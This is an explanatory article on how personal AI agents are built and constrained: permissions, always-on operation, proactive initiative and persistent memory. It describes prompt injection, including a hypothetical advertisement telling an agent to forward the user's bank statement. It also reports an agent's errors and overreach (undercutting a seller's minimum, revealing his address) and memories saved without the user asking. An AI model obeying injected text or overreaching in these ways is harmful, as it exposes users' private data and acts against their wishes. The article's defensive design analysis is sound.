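# Design constraints for personal AI agents: memory, permissions and user consent

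## What a personal AI agent is and what its design has to constrain

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts, devices and data. It may answer mail, move calendar entries, fill in forms, pay for things or negotiate with a buyer, often while the person is doing something else. Such agents reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Meta and OpenAI launched theirs three weeks apart.

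Chatbots and agents use the same kind of large language model, a program trained to continue text. A chatbot answers and waits, while an agent, as Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, runs the model in a loop, so it can take one step after another with nobody watching. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, similarly defines an agent as a language model combined with ordinary software that calls and executes external tools.

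To act for someone, an agent needs logins, permissions and some knowledge of the person. Its designers have to decide how much of each it gets and who may change that later.

### The loop, and a dentist appointment

Suppose a user tells the agent to book a dentist appointment for next week. The task needs only the free slots in the calendar, a name, a phone number and one message to the practice. But the agent has access to a mailbox that holds years of test results, bank statements and letters from insurers.

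The work then goes roughly like this:

1. A controlling program, which developers often call the harness, assembles a text for the model. This text, the context, contains the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, whatever the system remembers about the user, and the request.
2. The model produces a tool call, meaning a request that other software carry out a single operation. Here it might be a search of the calendar for free hours between Monday and Friday.
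3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and produces the next step, perhaps a message to the practice proposing Tuesday at ten. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing answer or the harness stops it.

The model produces only text. Every effect on the outside world passes through the harness at step 3, so that is the natural place for a check. The check can be ordinary program code, which always gives the same result for the same case (deterministic enforcement), a second AI model that judges each action (automated review), or a question to the user.

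Designers can also write their rules into the context at step 1. Mithun MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes a file, sometimes named soul.md, that sets out how an agent should behave and what it should not do without asking. Such a file is easy to write and change, but it only adds text to the context, so it cannot block a forbidden tool call if the model produces one anyway. Michael and Roesner therefore classify systems that rely on an agent's best efforts as having no known enforcement.

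Outside services usually run the calendar and the mailbox, and a connector links the agent to each. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A service offers a list of operations through an MCP server, and an agent that supports the format can call them. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* compares OpenAI's connectors to MCP. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a public beta of tools for building agents that connect to MCP servers, so a connector written once can now serve rival companies' agents.

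A connector also needs proof that the agent may act for the user, and the agent's system normally stores that proof. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's agent can use passwords without seeing them because they are kept in separate secure storage. OpenAI's agents, called dots, have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins since 2 December, once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the AI model never sees the password when dots use the password manager 1Password. Hiding the password from the agent protects it from theft but doesn't limit what the agent does once it is inside the account.

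The last component is persistent memory, which is information about the user that the system keeps and reuses beyond one conversation. Muse can act on a detail its user mentioned only once. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers. When arranging the dentist appointment, an agent that remembered the user's preference for mornings would have one less question to ask. Remembering a diagnosis wouldn't save any questions, and the agent could include it in the message to the dentist.

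Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its task needs. For the dentist task, that would be the free and busy hours of one week, one contact entry and the right to send one message. Connectors tend to grant more access than this. As Meta describes the email settings, users can let Muse read mail or let it send mail as well, whereas the dentist task requires only sending one message and, at most, reading the practice's reply. Payment accounts also expose more than a task needs. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card also gets the whole transaction history and processes it within seconds.

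### The products of 2026

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and it can read and send mail, use a browser, fill in forms and pay. OpenAI launched dots for paying users on 29 September and extended them to its Plus subscription on 2 December. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, entered beta in August. Mithun MK groups Google's Gemini Spark, in use by October, with the agents that run errands, read email and shop. Unlike the others, OpenClaw is an open-source project, created by Peter Steinberger and now under a foundation. People run it on their own hardware or a cheap rented server and connect it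 to messaging apps, calendar, email and files.

### What stays behind when the task is done

Companies advertise these agents as "always on", which conflates a running process, a memory and a set of access grants. Any one of these can remain after the others end.

The process is the loop. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and a dot works between conversations until the user pauses it. Even a small job needs some of this, because the practice may not answer until the next morning, and something has to be running, or start up again, to read the reply.

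An agent's memory persists after its process ends, and it can persist after a user changes the settings. A user can turn off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips reports that this does not automatically delete what the agent already received.

Access lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it. After a user approves one login, a dot stays signed in to that site until the session runs out or the user clears the cookies. A standing permission such as "always allow" lasts even longer, since it covers future actions without the user being asked again.

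Pausing an agent therefore doesn't disconnect the mailbox or clear the agent's memory. Disconnecting the mailbox doesn't delete what the agent already took from it; as Bagheri puts it, there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. A design can also be strict about one of the three and careless about another. An agent that starts only on request but keeps full mailbox access for a year is probably a greater risk than one that runs around the clock but can see only a calendar.

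### Where harm comes from

The simplest cause is error. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell some belongings on Facebook Marketplace, and for one item it appeared to suggest that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the mistake to Grantham-Philips. During the same trial, Muse also gave Robb's home address to a stranger. No attacker was involved in either incident. When booking a dentist appointment, a similar agent might choose the wrong week or attach an insurance letter that the practice never asked for. Attaching the letter would be overreach, meaning an action or data access that goes beyond what the user's task called for.

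In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, email or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and a stranger's email enter the same context as the same kind of input, and the model has no dependable way to separate instructions from information. For example, an agent might search the mailbox for the practice's phone number and open an advertisement containing an instruction for AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement to some address. If the model follows that instruction, the harness sends the statement with the user's authority, and the user sees nothing.

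An agent can leak what it reads if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Sophos, a security company, uses it to explain when agents become dangerous. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, turned the idea into a design rule. In Sophos's summary, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world.

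The dentist agent does all three as soon as it can search the mailbox. Cutting it off from old mail would help a great deal, since that removes the private letters and most of the hostile ones. But Sophos concedes that customers ask for agents that can read the user's data, understand outside information and take action. Muse does all of these by Meta's description, so its safety depends on additional safeguards. It asks the user before sensitive actions, and a separate "Sentinel" agent has to approve anything that goes out to the internet. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

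Tools can also be a source of risk. Whoever operates a connector sees the data the agent passes to it, and whatever the tool returns enters the agent's context and can carry a prompt injection. A booking plugin could ask for a date of birth and an insurance number that no appointment requires, and a compliant agent would look them up. Researchers disagree about how much to trust third-party tools. Some of the proposals Michael and Roesner reviewed explicitly trust them, and others treat them as adversaries.

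The interests of the company that runs the agent only partly overlap with the user's. Privacy International objected that an earlier OpenAI agent let the company train on ordinary customers' data by default, and argued that training should be opt-in. Meta's Muse also leaves it to users to opt out of training. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That would give Meta a stronger interest in purchases than its users have, though it isn't evidence that Muse steers anyone towards buying. Meta says that it keeps conversations and the data on a user's virtual machine away from its advertising systems.

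Researchers have studied these dangers unevenly. Of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, ten guard against a benign but fallible agent, which includes one misled by injected text. Six guard against third-party tools, two against outside data sources alone, and one against the provider. Another six have no stated threat model.

### The constraints

Five constraints recur in the research and, with more exceptions, in the products:

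- Explicit invocation: the agent begins work only when the user deliberately starts it or has set up the trigger.
- Opt-in memory: the system keeps information about the user beyond one conversation only if the user has turned that on, and keeps only what the user chose.
- Limited permissions: the agent holds the access that its task needs and no more.
- No self-made escalation: the agent cannot widen its own access, and any growth in what it can do needs the user's knowing consent.
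- Reversibility: where several actions would serve, the agent prefers one that the user can undo cheaply and in time.

Under these constraints, an assistant that books a dentist appointment is fairly limited. It starts when the user asks and sees only a week of free slots. If the phone number is missing, it asks the user for it, because it cannot open the mailbox without permission. It shows the user a draft of the message before sending it. Afterwards, it does not keep the practice's details unless the user wants it to.

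Each constraint protects against some harms better than others. Limited permissions help almost regardless of the cause, because an agent cannot forward a letter it cannot open, whether it is confused or hijacked. Reversibility lets the user undo a wrong booking but does little about a leaked bank statement. All five constraints are weaker against the provider, because in a hosted product the provider's own computers apply the rules. Meta has promised a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". Running OpenClaw at home removes the hosting company, but if the language model runs elsewhere, OpenClaw must still send the context there.

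Researchers and companies apply these ideas differently. Michael and Roesner developed a taxonomy to compare the 21 proposals and found that they varied widely in how users state their rules, how software translates those rules and what enforces them when the agent acts. A promise of "least privilege" or "control" therefore means little without those details.

The companies have also adopted some of the constraints more readily than others. Both big launches include limits on access. Meta lets people choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot may do on its own. Agents built for work often relax such limits, sometimes with good reason. The consumer products openly depart from the constraint that an agent should act only when explicitly invoked. Meta presents unprompted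 suggestions as a selling point of Muse, and OpenAI says the real value of dots is finished work that arrives before the user has thought to ask for it.

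## When the agent may start acting: explicit invocation and always-on operation

An agent that finishes work before its user thinks to ask has to be started by something other than the user. Such agents are recent. In 2025 Isa Fulford of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital that users still had to start every task for the company's ChatGPT agent, and that future agents should act without being asked. Dots now act without being asked. Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May 2026, relies more on schedules and triggers that its user sets up. Google has since renamed it Task, according to INSIDEA's *Gemini Spark (Now Called Task)* (2026).

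### Four ways to start

With a direct command, the user decides what the agent does and when. Someone who types "book me a dentist appointment for next week" knows what the agent is about to do, and the agent doesn't need to observe anything beforehand. Designers can still vary how deliberate the command must be. Android Authority found a switch for handing a request to Spark in a Gemini feature that Google appears to be developing. Users would have to turn the switch on manually for each chat.

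With a schedule, the user decides in advance what the agent will do, and the agent starts at the set time without another prompt. Gemini Spark can run a task once, or at intervals from hourly to yearly. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of a daily 7 AM review of email, calendar and Drive that tells the user what to prioritise. The user knows roughly what is running, but not what has reached the mailbox overnight, and may have forgotten the schedule. A forgotten task that books a check-up every six months would keep booking at the same practice after the user had moved to another city.

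The user can also choose an event as the trigger. Spark's Gmail monitors start a task when an email matching a filter arrives, and its topic monitors follow news, finance, sports or local events. The user knows the rule but not when an event has just triggered it, and some software has to watch for the event. Ordinary code can compare a sender's address with a filter without any AI model reading the message. But Google also suggests a monitor for emails from a manager that contain an action item, which requires software to read each of the manager's emails.

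Another weakness of event triggers is that other people can set them off. If any email about appointments starts the agent, a stranger can choose when it runs and supply the first text it reads, which makes prompt injection easier. A filter that accepts only the dental practice's address is much safer. Spark's users can create a time-based schedule by filling in a form, but they have to create and change event triggers by describing them to Gemini in conversation. Gemini therefore turns the user's words into the rule, and an error there could make the trigger broader than the user meant.

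When the agent starts on its own initiative, the user has chosen only some general goals and which apps to connect. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do that, the dot needs a record of the purchase and has to keep checking prices. Since any purchase might turn out to matter, it has to look at many of them. The user may not find out about any of this until the result arrives.

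Of these four ways to start, requiring explicit invocation rules out only the agent's own initiative. The rule doesn't limit how much the agent may look at, so an agent with a broad event trigger can comply and still examine every incoming message.

### When is a guess good enough?

An agent that has not been given a command has to guess what the user wants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when such a guess justifies an action. A 2026 university lecture by Mutlu still presents the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

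Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The developers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

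The choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a dental practice emails the user that a check-up is due, and the agent could book one for next week without being asked. The user either wants that appointment or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The values below are invented for this example and assume the user can cancel for free.

| | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
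|---|---|---|
| Agent books it | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Agent asks first | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Leave asking aside for the moment, and let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment, given what the agent has observed. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Booking: 1.0p + 0.8(1 − p)
- Doing nothing: 0.6p + 1.0(1 − p)

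The threshold, which Horvitz calls p\*, is the probability at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives 0.4p = 0.2(1 − p), so p\* is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. In general, let B be what the user gains when the agent does something wanted instead of nothing, and C what the user loses when it does something unwanted instead of nothing. Then

p\* = C / (B + C)

Above p\* the agent does better on average by acting, and below it by leaving things alone.

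Suppose the practice takes a large deposit that it doesn't refund. The utility of an unwanted booking falls from 0.8 to 0, so C rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and the threshold rises to 1.0 / 1.4, or about 71%. The agent has the same evidence about the user's wishes as before, but a 50% chance that the user wants the appointment no longer justifies booking it. The harm from delay can lower the threshold. If the user has a toothache and doing nothing is worth only 0.2 when they want an appointment, B doubles to 0.8 and the threshold drops to about 56%.

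If the agent can also ask the user, there are two thresholds instead of one. With the values in the table, doing nothing is best below 14%, asking is best between 14% and 60%, and booking is best above 60%. The deposit leaves the lower threshold at 14% but raises the upper one to about 90%, so a costly mistake mainly means that the agent should ask in a much wider range of cases.

Asking a question can also interrupt the user. If the user is concentrating on something else and the interruption lowers the value of both outcomes of asking by another 0.2, asking is no longer the best option at any probability in the deposit case. The formula would then have the agent switch from doing nothing to booking at 71%, which is hard to accept when it could ask an hour later. Horvitz allowed for this by treating timing as part of the problem. Data from several LookOut users showed that people preferred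 to spend longer reading longer emails before accepting help, though the delay levelled off for long messages. LookOut could postpone its offer to match, and it withdrew if nobody answered its question.

The rule is harder to apply to personal agents than to LookOut, because they can send messages or spend money, while LookOut's worst mistake was usually opening an unwanted window. LookOut also estimated the probability of only one narrow goal. An agent that reads a whole mailbox has to consider any goal its user might have, and its confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose it is 95% sure that the user wants the appointment, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. In the example with the deposit, it would book the appointment, for an expected utility of 0.6, when asking would have had an expected utility of 0.92.

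Someone also has to choose the utilities. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. In a commercial agent, the provider sets the defaults. A company that takes a cut of transactions, as Meta plans to with Muse, has a reason to set a smaller penalty for an unwanted purchase than its customer would.

For a personal agent, the larger gap is that none of these utilities includes the downside of gathering the evidence. The agent has to read the practice's email to calculate p, even if it then correctly does nothing. The omission mattered little for LookOut, which analysed messages the user had just opened, but it matters more when the agent goes through connected accounts while the user is asleep.

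### Background work in current products

Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that when users aren't working with their dots, the dots read connected apps with read-only tools to look for ways to help. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". Southern (2026) adds in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

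The read-only limit prevents a dot from sending or deleting anything with its research tools, but it doesn't narrow what the dot sees. The limit also applies only to the research, not to everything a dot does in the user's absence. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, dots can complete next steps in ongoing work as well as suggest them, and they ask for approval before sensitive actions.

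Google describes a narrower arrangement, in which tasks run in the background but Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. That description fits a Gmail monitor with a tight filter, but it is less reassuring for the daily 7 AM review, where the user has told the agent to look through email, calendar and Drive. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark can also draw on chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, so a short instruction can cover a lot of data.

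Spark makes its triggers easy to find. A Schedules page sorts them into ongoing, paused and completed, and a panel beside each task lists its schedules. Users can have up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks running at a time. They can pause schedules individually or pause them all by turning Spark off. Cancelling the subscription also pauses schedules, but tasks already in progress run to the end, so preventing an agent from starting new tasks doesn't necessarily stop the ones it is running.

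ChatGPT has a similar page where users can view, pause, edit or delete scheduled tasks. Some of these tasks search the web and connected apps and alert the user only when something has changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. This spares the user unnecessary notifications, but it also makes a lack of alerts a poor indication of what the system is doing. A task can use part of the user's allowance without posting an update because the model still does its processing in the background, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A list of triggers shows only what may run, so users would need a log of all runs, including those that produced no update, to know what did run and what it read.

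OpenAI also limits ChatGPT's scheduled tasks to at most one run an hour and may automatically pause unattended ones, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT*. The stated purpose is to reduce notifications. Automatic pausing also helps with consent, since a task that stops when nobody looks at its results is less likely to keep running after the user no longer wants it.

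### Why let an agent start by itself?

Some help is useful only if it comes unasked. People can't request a reminder of something they have forgotten or ask about a fraudulent payment they don't know has happened. OpenAI described an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Pulse, a ChatGPT feature from 2025, prepared daily suggestions. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argued more broadly that many people get little out of AI models, and that Pulse could help them even when they didn't think to ask or didn't know how.

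Explicit invocation also favours people who find commands easy to give. Someone who can't type comfortably, or who has trouble planning a task with several steps, may find it easier to say yes to an offer. In LookOut's hands-free mode, an animated character offered aloud to make an appointment, and the user could reply "sure" or "go away".

Anecdotes like the invoice don't show how often an agent's initiative goes right, though. To judge its threshold for acting, one would have to count both the unwanted invoices it prepared and the forgotten ones it missed. Unwanted help takes up attention even when it does no other damage. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* accepted that AI models wouldn't remain limited to a text box, but questioned how often people want one to contact them unprompted.

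Explicit invocation also makes permissions easier to limit, because a request gives everyone a standard for judging what the agent does. Booking a dentist appointment requires a week of free slots and one message, so opening a bank statement is plainly overreach. An agent looking for ways to help has no such task, and almost any document could turn out to be relevant. Least privilege is then very hard to apply, because nobody can say which access is more than the task needs. Attacks are also harder to notice when there is no request. If an injected instruction diverts an agent that the user has just started, the user may at least wonder why the appointment was never booked.

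These arguments are stronger for some kinds of help than for others. A fraud alert requires constant monitoring, but only of one account, and the agent only has to message the account's owner. A trigger that the user sets up once would work well here, provided it is dependable. Google warns that Spark's monitors are not ideal for time-critical tasks, and a Spark schedule won't run if the user has reached a usage limit. The forgotten invoice is harder to cover with a trigger, because the user would have to foresee what they would forget.

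### Between waiting and acting

Several designs keep some of the benefit of initiative without letting the agent act on its guesses. The most restrained is a setting in LookOut's manual mode, in which the program acted only when the user clicked its icon. With the setting on, LookOut put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have acted in an automatic mode, and hovering over the icon showed a summary of the intended action. Users could compare the program's guesses with their own wishes for a few weeks, without being interrupted, before trusting it with more. A personal agent could similarly keep a list of things it would have done.

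Pulse presented its suggestions once a day. According to VentureBeat, they might include a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present, and users could say what they wanted to see and when. Each day's suggestions disappeared unless the user saved them as a chat. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks, which let the user decide again when the agent would start. It launched dots three months later.

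An agent can go further by preparing work and stopping before the last step. The dot that wrote the invoice did this, as does one that waits for approval before requesting a refund. This suits tasks whose preparation affects nobody else. The agent can find a free slot and draft a message to the dentist, and if it guessed wrong, the user deletes the draft. In Horvitz's terms, C is then close to zero, so even a fairly weak guess can justify the work. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the rest to the user.

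All of these designs reduce the harm from a wrong guess, but the agent still reads just as much of the user's data. LookOut had to analyse each opened email to decide whether to show its check mark, and a dot that only makes suggestions still needs access to the data behind them. To limit this access, the designer has to restrict what the agent watches as well as what it does. The agent could watch only one sender, one account, or the message the user has open, for example.

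## What the agent remembers, and who decides

An agent that watches only one mailbox can still keep what it reads there long after the task is over. An agent's "memory" is text that other software saves and later puts back into the language model's context. The model itself doesn't store any of it.

### How a remark becomes a record

Suppose the user mentions, while arranging the dentist appointment, that mornings are best because a new anxiety medication makes them sleepy after lunch. A memory system can keep that remark as a note, part of a summary, or a passage in a searchable history.

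ChatGPT's original memory, from April 2024, consists of notes that the model writes during the conversation by making tool calls. A note might record that the user prefers morning appointments and takes medication for anxiety. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also saves notes during the chat and sorts them into short files by topic, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

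Notes go out of date, so OpenAI added a background process that goes through many conversations and writes a summary of what they reveal. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, the process updates the memory to say that the user went. OpenAI introduced the process in 2025 and launched a much more capable version in June 2026.

With a searchable history, the system keeps the conversations themselves and searches them when needed. Many agents do this with a vector database, as *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains. The software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the passages closest to the current request.

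A memory in any form has an effect only when it re-enters the context. In September 2025, Willison contrasted two ways of doing this. ChatGPT automatically included details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one, while Claude looked them up with tool calls that the user could see. Automatic inclusion would put the medication note into the context even when the user only wanted a recipe. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now describes a more selective system, which looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve a response and may list some of its sources below the response.

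Users can also add to an agent's memory without typing anything. ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

Some designs let memories fade. Gu and colleagues start from a formula in which the chance of retrieving a memory after time t is e^(−λt), where λ sets the speed of forgetting. If λ is 0.05 per day, the chance halves in about two weeks and is near 1% after three months. Their system also factors in how often a memory proves useful. This keeps the store small, but usefulness to the system doesn't reliably predict what a person wants kept. For example, the system would keep a remark about anxiety that comes up every week but might lose a penicillin allergy mentioned once.

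### Who starts a memory?

Users can tell an assistant to remember something, or the assistant can save it without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often each happens, using ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users obtained under European data protection law and donated. It covers 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these users. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory" and found one in only 84 cases (4%), so ChatGPT had started the other 96% on its own.

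Keyword searches miss requests that are phrased differently. The paper lists only English trigger phrases, although most of the donors lived in continental Europe. But a larger study with a broader search found nearly the same result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and classified 95.36% of the entries as automatic.

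Neither figure measures how many of these memories were unwelcome. A user who says "I'm vegetarian" may be glad not to have to repeat it. Both studies cover the older saved notes. OpenAI says dreaming relies less on explicit requests, so the share of memories users ask for has probably fallen further.

OpenAI's descriptions of saved memories differ. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Only the broader description fits the measurements.

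OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. About 7% of all entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the data and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

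Saving a remark can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saved questions about passing symptoms as lasting traits of the user. If someone asks about a cough in March, their agent could still be treating it as a chronic condition in October. Acting on inferences carries a similar risk. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes an imagined agent that notices its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings and starts booking a table, although the user is trying to drink less.

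### Four levels of control

Users can limit memory for the whole account, for a single item, for one conversation, or for a kind of information.

| Control | When the user must act | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Account switch | Before sharing what they want kept out | Anything the system saves while memory is on |
| Single item | After the system has saved it | Whatever the user doesn't notice or can't find |
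| Temporary conversation | Before the first message | Disclosures in a chat that began as an ordinary one |
| Standing rule | Once, in advance | Information that the rule omits or the software misclassifies |

Turning memory off for the whole account loses useful memories along with unwanted ones, and the effect differs between products. Suppose someone turns memory off for a month while asking about a divorce, then turns it on again. Claude leaves that month's conversations out of its memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT may create memories from any of that month's conversations still in the chat history.

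Control over single items is more precise but depends on the user checking what is stored. Claude users can read, edit and delete each topic file. ChatGPT's newer memory offers a summary that can omit details, and its "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place. Meta says users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can type something like "Forget that I'm a vegan" or delete the detail in the settings. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation can leave behind a memory made from it.

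Temporary conversations, which Claude calls incognito chats, create no memories, but users must choose them before the first message, when they often don't know what they will end up sharing. Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single ordinary chat, with the same restriction. That chat stays in the history, where Claude can find it when searching from other conversations. If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may then use it for personalisation.

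A standing rule covers disclosures that the user didn't foresee. Under the rule Claude has had since August 2026, it doesn't save topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity by default. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. Anthropic also designed Claude not to save anything from a chat in which it used the user's linked financial accounts. That rule depends on where the information came from, which software can establish more easily than whether a sentence is sensitive. According to Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?*, the company's assistant, Vibe, remembers only what users explicitly tell it and isn't designed to keep what their prompts merely imply.

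### FENCE and the things people want forgotten

Companies chose those categories, whereas *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) based its categories on users' experiences. The team recruited 146 adults in the United States who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and collected 179 incidents from them. Three researchers sorted the first 30 incidents into 14 categories, and two of them added a fifteenth while sorting the rest. No new categories appeared after 96 participants, so the team recruited the other 50 to check, and again found none.

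| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identifying information | Name, address, username |
| Health | Diagnosis, medication, therapy |
| Finances | Debt, income, benefits |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Custody dispute, immigration case |
| Professional identity and career | Job search, poor performance |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Pregnancy, fertility |
| Romantic and intimate relationships | Breakup, jealousy |
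| Family and close relations | Private details of a child or parent |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflict with a coworker or neighbour |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Loneliness, shame, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Adverse events and trauma | Abuse, bereavement, eviction |
| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, adult-content work |
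| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, family migration |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, party preference |

Several of these, including negative self-image and conflicts with acquaintances, are missing from the topics Anthropic names. The boundaries also depend on more than the subject. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. The study can't show how common each concern is, because everyone in it had already wanted something forgotten.

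Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a gate between the conversation and the memory store. It works as follows:

1. During set-up, the user chooses which categories to keep out of memory. All 15 are selected at first.
2. When a message arrives, a small language model running locally, Qwen3.5-9B, decides which categories it falls into.
3. The software compares these with the user's choices. If any match, it excludes the whole conversation from memory.
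4. A banner names the categories, and the conversation becomes "vanishing". The user can continue it, but FENCE deletes it after 24 hours, or after up to a week if the user prefers.
5. The user can switch the conversation to "protected", which keeps it in the history but out of memory, or to "normal", which allows memory again.

The user in the dentist example could therefore mention the medication and get a morning appointment without leaving behind a note about anxiety. The assistant still sees the disclosure during the task. Google also receives the text, because its Gemini model writes the replies. FENCE doesn't address a provider's use of data for training, staff access, or server breaches.

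How well the gate works depends on the classifier. The researchers tested four models on 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, and compared the models' labels with the majority view of three people. Qwen found 82% of the category matches, and 68% of the matches it reported were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and 66% of its reported matches were right. All four models did much worse on cases where the three people disagreed, such as whether a serious workplace injury counted as an adverse life event.

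Xu and colleagues accept false alarms as the lesser error because, they argue, a user can add something back to memory but can't easily undo an unwanted memory. This argument is persuasive for a protected chat but weaker for a vanishing chat, because a user who misses the banner can lose a harmless conversation altogether within a day.

The researchers compared FENCE with ordinary memory management in hour-long video sessions with 15 people. Each participant did the same task with both systems, in varying order. The task used a fictional situation modelled on something the participant had once wanted an AI to forget. The ordinary system let participants inspect and delete memories afterwards, and FENCE added the category rules to the same controls.

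With the ordinary version, only three of the 15 participants found the memory settings unaided when asked to deal with information they didn't want kept. Seven asked the AI to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. One participant got the AI to confirm that it had forgotten a phone number, but saw the number still on the screen and didn't believe the confirmation.

Participants rated FENCE higher on most measures. The median score for understanding what the system would remember rose from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, and 12 of the 15 participants gave FENCE the higher score. Trust rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, and usability from 5.75 to 6.25 out of 7. Mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants objected to the gate's breadth. One pointed out that excluding a whole conversation would be a poor choice for a chat with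 months of unrelated material, and that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's trauma.

A single session with fifteen people can show that an idea is promising, but not much more. The participants were all English speakers in the United States, and all had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Their ratings measure impressions, not how many unwanted memories FENCE would prevent over months of use. FENCE's set-up also explained how its memory worked, so some of the gain in understanding may have come from the explanation rather than the gate. Xu and colleagues note that participants didn't find the assistant less useful with FENCE, but a single task gave them little chance to need a memory that hadn't been saved.

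### On or off by default

If most people can't find the controls, the default largely decides what an assistant keeps. Memory is on by default in the main assistants:

- **ChatGPT:** Popular Science reports that memories are on by default. OpenAI's help page explains how to turn them off and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.
- **Claude:** Memory is on for personal plans, with sensitive topics off. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026 it also starts on for each member, whereas in older ones members have to turn it on.
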